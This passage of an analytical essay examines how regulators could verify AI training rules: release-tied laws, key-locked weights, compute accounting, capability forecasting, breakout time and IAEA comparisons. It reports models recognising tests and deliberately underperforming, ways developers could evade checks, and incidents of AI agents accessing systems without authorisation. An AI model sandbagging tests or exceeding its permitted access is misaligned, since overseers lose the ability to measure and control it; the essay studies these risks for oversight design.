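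The Commission also has stronger powers. Article 93 of the Act lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, a developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, the same as the fine needed to deter the violation in the invented case. But these powers are best suited to use after release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

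California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, is also tied to release. A developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, but no agency has to approve the model.

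| Rule | Triggering event | Deadline | Who receives the information | Must anyone approve release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or it becomes known that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Placing a model on the EU market | Before release | AI Office | No |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | No |

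The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Even the original version let developers judge the risk themselves, since it didn't require an agency to approve each model before release.

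These European and Californian rules therefore require developers to produce evidence around the time of release, but not to wait for a verifier to check it. A developer that lied in its report could release the model and keep earning from it until someone discovered the lie.

### Locking the finished model

Harack and colleagues describe a technical way to make the developer wait. The finished model would leave the data centre only in encrypted form, and nobody could decrypt it without keys from both sides. They propose it for agreements between states, but a regulator could in principle use the same arrangement with a company. It would work as follows:

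1. Before the run, the developer and the verifier each supply an encryption key. They also confirm that the data centre's hardware will apply both keys to any weights that leave it.
2. The developer trains the model. When the run ends, it can take away an encrypted copy but can't use it.
3. The encrypted model goes to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. The computers there check the model and its training records without showing them to the verifier.
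4. If the model passes, the verifier gives the developer its key. The developer can then decrypt its own copy, while the verifier never sees the weights.
5. If the results are inconsistent, the verifier keeps its key until the developer has resolved the problem.

In the invented case, the violating model is worth $1,000 million over a seven-week lead, or about $20 million a day. If the developer can use the model as soon as the run ends, it earns another $20 million for each day the check is late. If the model is locked until the check finishes, the developer earns nothing while it waits, and rivals still catch up on the same date, so each day of waiting costs it $20 million. A compliant developer loses about $14 million a day under the same lock, so both want the check to finish quickly.

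The lock also greatly reduces the fine needed for deterrence. If the developer never gets the key, the value it retains could fall from 80% to nearly zero. A 30% chance of detection is then enough without any fine, because the expected loss (30% of $1,000 million) matches the $300 million gain from violating. Without the lock, even certain detection was not enough unless there was also a fine. The developer may still keep some know-how from the run. If that were worth 10% of the model's value, a 30% chance of detection would require a fine of $100 million.

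A developer that expects to lose millions of dollars a day has a reason to prepare its records during the run and answer questions promptly. It might even ask the verifier to replay parts of the transcript during training, to leave less work for the end. But a violator would want the check to be superficial as well as quick, so the developer and verifier would need to agree on the tests before the run, when neither knows how they will turn out.

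Automated tests may not settle every dispute. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine selected material inside the neutral data centre and send out only one bit, a yes or no, for each judgement. The assessors would remember what they saw, so the developer might demand restrictions afterwards, such as a ban on working for any state or major AI company for several years. Harack and colleagues also mention much stricter controls, including years of living in an isolated facility, but consider these unworkable in most situations.

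### How the lock could fail

The lock is only as secure as the hardware that applies it. It could use confidential computing, but the weakness of that technology against physical attacks is a serious problem because a state that controls the data centre would have plenty of time and access to carry one out. A secure processor next to the AI chips could enforce the rules instead, though Harack and colleagues describe this option as more speculative. Large models also run on many chips at once, so the lock would probably have to cover a whole group of chips. The hardware would have to recognise every file that contains weights, including late checkpoints.

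Encrypting the weights doesn't stop the model from leaking in other ways. Harack and colleagues mention model extraction, in which someone asks a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. The hardware can't encrypt everything that leaves the data centre, because users have to be able to read the model's answers. If the developer could run the model inside the data centre before the check, it could use the model within the company or train another model on its answers, all without the key. The lock would therefore need to block removal of the weights and any use of the model other than tests that both sides had approved.

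The verifier could also abuse its position. If it is a rival state, it benefits from every day the developer's model stays locked, and it can always claim to have found another inconsistency. Keeping the key for 30 days without good reason would cost the compliant developer in the invented case about $430 million. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a dispute could end the agreement altogether. The developer would then presumably never get the model and would have to train it again.

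A deadline for handing over the key, like the one for approving runs in MIRI's draft treaty, would limit this risk. But if the key were released automatically, a violator would again have a reason to stall until the deadline. The clock could stop whenever the developer failed to provide something it owed, but someone would have to decide which side was causing the delay. A neutral third party could make that decision and hold a spare copy of the verifier's key. Both sides would have to trust it, since it could help the developer unlock a model that had failed the check.

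## How early a violation can be seen

A pre-release check examines a finished model, but many violations leave evidence long before a run ends. How early the evidence appears depends on what the rule forbids. Suppose the hypothetical 100-day run has 80 days of pretraining, then 20 days of reinforcement learning, and the developer breaks several kinds of rule during it.

### Compute, data and methods

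A developer breaks a compute cap at a specific moment, which in this run is day 40. An earlier check can find only a plan to break it. But the verifier can work out the earliest day a violation is possible. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, so a developer with 100,000 of them couldn't do so before day 29, even if every chip worked on the same run. At 60% utilisation, it could do so on about day 19.

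After that, the verifier has to account for how the developer used its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. This gets harder as time passes. By day 40, the 100,000 chips have provided 4 million chip-days, and the verifier can rule out a hidden run at the cap by accounting for 28% of them. By day 100, it has to account for 71%. If the developer has declared a run at 95% of the cap, it could exceed the cap by secretly adding another 5%, which would take only about 1.4% of its chip time over the 100 days.

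How early the verifier can prove the violation also depends on how precisely it can measure. If its estimate could be 10% too high, it can't prove the violation until day 44, and if the estimate could be twice the true value, it has to wait until day 80.

People may reveal a plan before any computation is recorded. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. On day 0, a whistleblower could expose the plan to exceed the cap, but the developer could still deny that it would have carried it out.

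A verifier can find banned data as soon as the developer commits to a dataset, if the verifier is also allowed to inspect the contents. If one document in 10,000 is banned, a random sample of 30,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one banned document. If the developer leaves banned data out of its declared dataset and adds it on day 60, the first evidence appears when the chips load it. The verifier would then need logs of the loaded data, or would have to check the training transcript later to find the discrepancy. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate some of the banned data itself, so nobody can inspect that data in advance.

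A forbidden training method shows up in the code and logs once the developer uses it, but some limits on methods are cumulative. Shavit gives the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning as one example of what a verifier could measure. If a rule allowed at most 15%, the 100-day run would reach that limit on day 95, assuming that every step takes equally long. Until then, the developer could still comply by stopping early.

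Checking compliance with a limit on capabilities requires measuring or forecasting them. If the limit applies to every model that exists, the developer violates it as soon as a checkpoint exceeds the permitted score. If it applies only to released models, there is no violation until release, however capable the checkpoints are.

| Rule | What happens in the run | Earliest warning | Earliest proof |
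|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | Total passes the cap on day 40 | Day 0, from a true plan | Day 40 with an exact count, day 80 if the estimate could be twice the true total |
| Data ban | Banned text enters training on day 60 | Day 0, if the text is in the declared dataset | Day 60, from the loaded data |
| Ban on a technique | Developer uses it from day 80 | When the developer submits the code | Day 80, from code and logs |
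| Reinforcement learning limited to 15% of steps | Share passes 15% on day 95 | Day 0, from a true plan | Day 95 |
| Maximum test score of 50 for any model | A checkpoint passes 50 on day 90 | Before day 0, from a forecast | Day 90, if the verifier tests that checkpoint |

Shavit also suggests combining these properties, for example by forbidding a model from exceeding a certain score if it has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. A verifier could then use the compute count, which is available early, to decide which runs need frequent capability tests.

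### Forecasting the finished model

Researchers have known since 2020 that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. But loss doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and in 2023 Shavit considered extrapolations from it too unreliable for predicting abilities. Newer methods are more accurate, at least on some tests.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, trained nine models at the Chinese company ByteDance, with between 122 million and 70 billion weights. They used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest one's scores on eight benchmarks. A single curve often fits a benchmark badly because small models can already answer some questions and make no progress on others. Xu and colleagues therefore had each small model attempt every question 100 times, grouped questions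 whose success rates rose in similar ways, and fitted a curve to each group:

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here y is the expected accuracy after C FLOP of training, g is the score from guessing, a and b determine how accuracy rises with compute, and c limits how high accuracy can go. The researchers set aside groups without a usable trend and estimated the full score from the rest, using existing models' results to calibrate the relationship.

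The average error in Xu and colleagues' forecasts was 1.55 percentage points and the largest was 2.68, on school-level maths problems. The four other methods they tried had largest errors of between 6 and 13 points. But their own method was less reliable for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The average error rose to 3.11 points, and the forecast for a coding benchmark was off by 8.11. Forecasts for two other benchmarks, one for mixed reasoning problems and one for reading comprehension, were also off by more than five points, and Xu and colleagues regard forecasts with errors that large as invalid.

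Other evidence suggests that many abilities don't improve predictably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, it got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that the trends differed for three, partly because of details such as the number of answer choices. They caution that both sets of data could share unknown biases and that better methods may overcome some of the difficulty. The ByteDance method is an attempt to do so, but it still needs small models that resemble the large one.

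The developer would usually have to supply those small models, and it could train them badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. They saw no usable trend when they tried only four or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A verifier that relied on the developer's forecast would therefore have to check both the small models' scores and how thoroughly the developer had tuned those models.

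Forecasting during reinforcement learning is easier in one respect, because the verifier can use the beginning of the same run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. They tested the model on 1,000 maths problems held back from training, so the result shows they could predict improvement on the kind of problem the model was practising, while a rule on dangerous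 capabilities would often concern other abilities.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this kind of forecast on other abilities. The researchers fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning. The researchers also compared the curve that has a ceiling with one that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the early data almost equally well, but the run trained only on maths kept rising, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off.

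The choice of curve matters when a model is close to a limit. Suppose the model in the 100-day run scores 44 after five days of reinforcement learning and 47 after ten. The curve without a ceiling predicts 50 on day 100, but a curve that levels off might predict 48. If the limit is 49, the verifier can't tell on day 90 whether the developer is about to break it.

A verifier might also make a useful forecast on day 80, before reinforcement learning starts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.93 to −0.99 between pretraining loss and performance after reinforcement learning. The correlation was strongest after the most reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss was less closely related to performance before reinforcement learning. On day 80, the loss may therefore be a better guide to the finished model than a low test score.

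All of this research predicts ordinary benchmark scores. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast to within two points how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

### Testing the wrong checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint directly avoids extrapolating from small models, but an unfinished model tends to look weaker than it should. Developers usually make the updates smaller towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run hasn't had this improvement. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints after 20 billion and 40 billion tokens of a longer run with models that completed a full schedule on the same number of tokens. The checkpoints scored consistently lower on both general tasks and maths. So even if a checkpoint passes on day 50, a model with the same amount of training might fail if the developer finished it properly. The verifier could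 ask the developer to finish a copy of the checkpoint, which would take some extra compute.

Scores can also go up and down between checkpoints. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) documents this and finds that combining several checkpoints makes the results steadier. A verifier that tested only one checkpoint might raise a false alarm if its score was unusually high, or miss a violation if it was unusually low.

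Late checkpoints can differ as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in six of ten. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

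Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If both checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts at "The Last Ones" succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) make a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found the early checkpoint close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the later one much stronger.

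According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave selected partners access to the later checkpoint on 7 April, so AISI's published pre-deployment results came from a weaker version than those partners received. The results don't show what Anthropic changed between the two checkpoints, or when the additional ability appeared. They also don't show that either version could attack a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

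A verifier can avoid testing the wrong version of a model by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to confirm that the code and weights match those used in training or deployment, though it would need better protection against physical attacks.

### Weaknesses of late tests

A finished model may be better at recognising tests than it was earlier in training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported an experimental reinforcement learning run in which the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. This was a single run, and a model that recognises a test may still try its best. But if it deliberately does badly, a late test could miss an ability that an earlier test would have revealed. Comparing its score with those of earlier checkpoints could help, because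 an unexplained fall would be suspicious.

The test may also be too easy for the finished model. AISI uses a set of cybersecurity tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete reliably, and the longest takes a human expert about 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. A verifier enforcing a limit of, say, 24 hours couldn't tell from these results whether the model had crossed it, and would need a test with tasks beyond that limit. Epoch AI adds that it was hard to see how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 because benchmarks were near their maximum score.

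### Ability gained after a check

A model can become more capable after a check without any change to its weights. AISI normally limits each of these cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple software for using tools, so that results are comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. Under the token limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. By allowing more tokens or providing better tools, a developer or customer could therefore bring a model above a capability limit that it was below during the check.

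Further tuning can have a large effect with relatively little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. In the 100-day run, three days of tuning would use the same proportion of the compute used in the first 80 days, so a check on day 80 could be out of date by day 83.

The training method matters as well as the amount of tuning. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling on its success rate rose from 52% to 61%. A developer could pass a check based on a forecast of 52% and then make this change. The verifier should therefore treat a significant change to the training method as a reason for a new forecast, even if the data and planned compute stay the same.

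Repeating checks whenever total compute doubles would miss most of this, because total compute rises by only a quarter from day 80 to day 100. A better rule would be to measure reinforcement learning compute separately and require a test each time it doubled. If the first test came on day 81, after one day of reinforcement learning, the next would come on days 82, 84, 88 and 96, and the last when the run ended. If ability rises by about the same amount with each doubling, as it did in one of the two runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the model would improve by about the same amount between each consecutive pair of the first five tests.

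After the run, any change to the weights would produce a new fingerprint, which could trigger another check. New tools and larger token budgets wouldn't change the fingerprint. The verifier can allow for them by testing with good tools and a generous budget from the start, but it can't anticipate every improvement, so some checks would also have to happen on a schedule.

### Missed violations and false alarms

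Suppose a rule sets a maximum score of 50 on a test of a dangerous ability. Out of 100 runs, 90 would end at 46 and ten at 54. The verifier can forecast these scores early or test the finished models. Assume that the forecast errors are normally distributed and unbiased, and as large on average as those of Xu and colleagues. Average errors of 1.55 and 3.11 points then correspond to standard deviations of about 1.9 and 3.9 points. For the late test, assume that the score is accurate except that 20.6% of the violating models recognise the test and deliberately score below 50. This is a pessimistic use of the figure from Apollo Research and OpenAI.

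| Test | Alarm if the score is above | Violations missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast, average error 1.55 | 50 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Early forecast, average error 3.11 | 50 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Early forecast, average error 3.11 | 47 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Test of the finished model | 50 | 2.1 | 0 |

With the larger forecast error, most early alarms are false even though each forecast is right about 85% of the time, because there are nine compliant runs for every violating one. The late test misses slightly more violations but raises no false alarms. If the two tests' errors are independent, both would miss only about 0.3 of the ten violations. The real figure could be higher, because a developer that knew how to evade one test might also be able to evade the other.

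Whether the verifier should lower the early alarm to 47 depends on what happens after an alarm. Lowering it catches about 1.2 more violations but adds about 22 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed violation costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. In the invented case, a three-day pause costs a compliant developer about $49 million, so a missed violation would have to cost more than about $940 million. If an alarm leads only to a half-hour pause, which wastes about $42,000 of computing time, that figure falls to about $800,000. A verifier can therefore tolerate many early false alarms if it responds by copying a checkpoint and testing it more thoroughly, and stops the run only if those tests confirm the forecast.

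## How late a check can come and still prevent harm

An alarm can prevent harm only if someone acts on it in time. Let D be the detection delay, R the time the verifier needs to respond, and T the time from the violation until the developer can gain from it or do harm with it. Prevention requires

D + R < T

In the hypothetical 100-day run, the developer breaks the compute cap on day 40 and has a finished model on day 100. If the cap is meant to stop anyone from using that model, T is 60 days. A verifier that needs two weeks to confirm the violation and lock the weights must learn of it before day 86, so a check on day 130 is too late. If the cap is meant only to keep the model from the public, and the developer plans to release it on day 160, T is 120 days, and a check on day 130 leaves 30 days to respond.

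With regular inspections, the worst case is a violation just after an inspector leaves. The detection delay is then the full interval between inspections plus the time needed to analyse the findings. If T is 60 days, the response takes 14 days and the analysis takes seven, inspections have to be less than 39 days apart.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives three reasons slow or unreliable detection makes violations more likely to do harm. States have less to fear from breaking the agreement, they have more reason to break it first because they expect others to, and a violator is less likely to be stopped.

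### How the nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on a similar comparison. Its safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope U-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% U-235.

The starting point is the conversion time, which the IAEA's glossary defines as the time needed to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and finished all the other parts. It leaves out transporting the material and assembling the weapon. An IAEA (2014) document on safeguards gives the corresponding goals for detecting a sudden diversion:

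| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU compounds that have not been in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% U-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goal equals the longest estimate in the last two rows and exceeds it in the first two, so none of these goals leaves time for a response if conversion takes as long as the IAEA estimates. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) calculates that the United States made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore accepts the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days for metal but finds the one-month goal puzzling. He also argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work.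 The IAEA's staff couldn't report to its Board of Governors, and the board to the UN Security Council, in that time.

But the conversion time is a worst case, because few states would have everything else ready. The IAEA also has ways to learn about a diversion between inspections. By the end of 2013, it had 278 remotely monitored surveillance and radiation systems in 22 states. Some operators submit time-stamped declarations that they can't take back, and the IAEA checks a random selection. This is much like having an AI developer commit to its training records early and checking samples later.

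Both detection and response have been slow in Iran since 2025. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the inspectors stopped work. On 30 July, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said verification of its HEU was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA still couldn't verify the stockpile in November 2026, 17 months after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The stockpile included about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that enrichment, it would contain about 264 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

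The response to the board's finding took about three and a half months or about 15 months, depending on what counts as a response. Older UN resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment came back into force on 28 September 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran rejects this, and the IAEA had no access to check whether enrichment had stopped. The board referred Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

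War interrupted both the inspections and the diplomacy, so these delays are not typical. But a state that broke an AI agreement could also refuse access, and an inspection schedule would not help the verifier get in.

Slow detection has done less damage when the violator still had years of work ahead. Baker finds that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Each of those weapons programmes was still discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, although Iraq came close. How much time a verifier of AI training would have depends on how far the developer is from a dangerous model when it breaks the rule.

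### AI breakout time

A state's breakout time is how long it would need to get from its permitted nuclear activities to a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's at one year or more. A 2026 proposal for pausing frontier AI applies the same idea to models. It would set the limit on capability far enough below a dangerous level that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to reach it. The dangerous level would include AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that can enable attacks with biological weapons. The two-to-three-year target leaves a margin for error, so that the true breakout time is at least one year.

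The proposal therefore lengthens the breakout time (T), while most other measures shorten the detection time (D) or the response time (R). If breakout took two years, a response that took 15 months, as long as it took to refer Iran to the Security Council, would still leave nine months for detection.

The comparison with uranium is weakest on copying. An inspector who measures a uranium stock can notice if someone has diverted 25 kg, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Copying can also sharply reduce the time to harm, because someone who takes the checkpoint from day 99 of the 100-day run has only one day of training left. The proposal includes destroying the weights of the most capable models, but a violator could then start from the best model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that this model is about four months behind the frontier, so at the current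 pace, destroying the frontier models would add only about four months to the breakout time.

Progress in AI may also speed up as a violator gets closer to the dangerous level. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state enrich the other half, but a more capable model can help build its successor. Let T₀ be the breakout time at today's constant pace, in years, and suppose the pace doubles every h years. The actual breakout time is then

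T = h × log₂(1 + T₀ × ln 2 / h)

With a three-year target for T₀, the actual breakout time is still more than a year if the pace doubles every year (about 19 months) or every six months (about 14 months), but it falls below ten months if the pace doubles every three months. A strict limit on chips could slow a violator down, so the proposal would adjust both the chip limit and the permitted capability as conditions change.

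It would need to adjust them often, because the inputs needed for a dangerous model also change. A significant quantity of uranium is the same every year, whereas Rahman cites an estimate that pretraining algorithms become three times as efficient annually. At that rate, a violator could do with 1,000 chips in a year what now takes 3,000. Researchers also lack a record like the one Cochran used to check the conversion time for uranium. Nobody has measured how long it takes to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one, so any estimate of AI breakout time rests largely on judgement.

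### Harm before release

A check shortly before release comes early enough only if the harm begins with release. Developers often have a working model much earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025, it said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before selected partners got access in April 2026. Companies rarely publish such dates, so these few cases can't establish a typical delay, but they suggest that weeks or months of internal use are common among frontier developers.

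Suppose that reinforcement learning starts on day 80 of the 100-day run, the developer releases the model on day 160, and the verifier needs 14 days to respond.

| Harm that the rule should prevent | Earliest day of harm | Day by which the verifier must know |
|---|---|---|
| The unfinished model attacks outside systems during reinforcement learning | 80 | 66 |
| Someone steals a nearly finished checkpoint | 95 | 81 |
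| The developer uses the finished model to speed up its own AI research | 100 | 86 |
| A customer misuses the released model | 160 | 146 |

A check on day 130 is early enough only for the last of these. The key-based lock that Harack and colleagues describe could block internal use of the finished model until the check is finished, but it would come too late for anything that happened during training.

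Something like the first case happened on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and government spending at the time. The portal contained aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

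BOL News, citing the Australian government, reports that OpenAI discovered the incident in August, 44 to 74 days after the access. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that OpenAI emailed a public mailbox, and that the agency responsible for the portal took five more days to report the incident to Australia's cyber security centre. The government's own systems hadn't detected the access.

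In total, 84 days passed before the government learned of the problem. If a verifier had to wait that long after the developer crossed the cap on day 40, it would find out on day 124, more than three weeks after the run had ended. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the problem. A rule requiring immediate notification would have removed the 10 to 40 days of reporting delay, but the remaining 44 to 74 days would still have exceeded the IAEA's one-month goal.

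Anthropic's disclosures involved similar delays. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure, but these dates alone don't show when Anthropic learned of the breaches.

Detection was faster in a case where the victim noticed the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible. But most violations of a training rule have no outside victim to report them.

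These were failures of containment and reporting, and there is no proof that either company was trying to delay a compliance check. They still help in estimating detection delays because they involved the companies' own agents. If a company can take weeks or months to notice what its own systems have done, an outside verifier that relies on its reports can't expect to find out sooner. A developer that wanted to hide a violation would presumably take longer to report it, if it reported it at all.

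### What a late check can undo

A verifier that is too late to prevent a violation may still be able to take away what the developer gained from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. The FTC alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019, the photo app maker Everalbum used facial images from its users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. An order that became final in May 2021 imposed no fine but gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with its users' biometric data.

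Later orders went further. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial images and the algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same.

The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word that it had complied. The company had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury, submit a compliance report and keep records that the FTC could request. The order didn't require an outside expert to test whether the models were gone. Lying is a serious risk for the people who sign, but only if someone can find out that a copy still exists.

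A copy kept in violation of a deletion order would be difficult to find, because a two-terabyte copy of a frontier model fits on a single disk and uses no power in storage. It would be easier to detect someone using the copy, since a model that size needs many chips to serve a large number of users. A verifier could therefore supplement a deletion order by monitoring large data centres for signs of the model. Monitoring wouldn't work well if the copy served only a few users, or if the developer had already trained another model on the deleted model's answers.

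Deletion also can't recover what the developer has already earned or learned. In the earlier formula for retained value, deletion mainly reduces the value still to come, so it takes away less the later it happens. The order against Everalbum, for example, became final 21 months after the end of the period in which, according to the FTC, the company had used the images.

A developer can lose a release but keep much of the work behind it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version from before the final tuning, for further training. OpenAI made this safety decision itself, and no regulator had found that the model broke a rule.

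If a regulator had blocked the release of a violating model on the same terms, the penalty could have been fairly small. In the 100-day run, which costs $2 million a day, pretraining takes 80 days and costs $160 million. A developer that lost the tuned model but kept the base would have to repeat only the last 20 days of training, for $40 million. It would also lose sales in the meantime, but it would have a new model much sooner than a developer that had to start again.

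Letting the developer keep the base model makes sense if the violation happened only during tuning, for example through a banned technique. It makes less sense under the compute cap, because the run has used twice the permitted compute by the end of pretraining, so the base model already violates the rule. A deletion order should therefore specify the last checkpoint that complied and cover everything the developer trained from later ones.

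### Why late detection may still be worthwhile

Supporters of late checks can reply that preventing each violation is only part of a verifier's job. The IAEA's objective, which Cochran quotes, includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The IAEA's criteria set the chance of detection at 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection, so it doesn't aim for certainty. A developer that expects to be caught after the run may decide not to break the rule, even if the verifier could not have stopped it in time.

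Proof of an old violation can also justify penalties that don't depend on recovering the model. A regulator could fine the developer, refuse to approve its next run or require closer monitoring. For a company that expects to train many models, losing permission for the next one could cost more than the current model is worth. Losing permission is less of a threat to a state, which might leave the agreement instead.

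Investigators can also use a late discovery to improve the next rule. According to Baker, policymakers greatly strengthened the inspection system because Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. After the Medicare incident, Australia set up a task force to investigate the breach and check whether its network security was adequate. A verifier could use sealed checkpoints from a violating run to find out when a dangerous ability first appeared and which earlier measurements would have predicted it. It could then use those measurements to decide when to check future runs.

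These benefits are greatest when violations are limited in scale and the developer has a lot to lose afterwards, and much smaller if a single violation could cause a catastrophe. A penalty also doesn't stop thieves who have already copied the weights, because they never agreed to the rule and the verifier may not know who they are.

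## Whether the developer should know when the check will come

If inspections happen on regular, known dates, a developer can break the rule the day after an inspector leaves and have the longest possible time before the next visit. Keeping the dates secret removes this safe interval. But secrecy has drawbacks, and in some models of inspection the verifier does no worse by publishing its schedule.

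### A game with two halves

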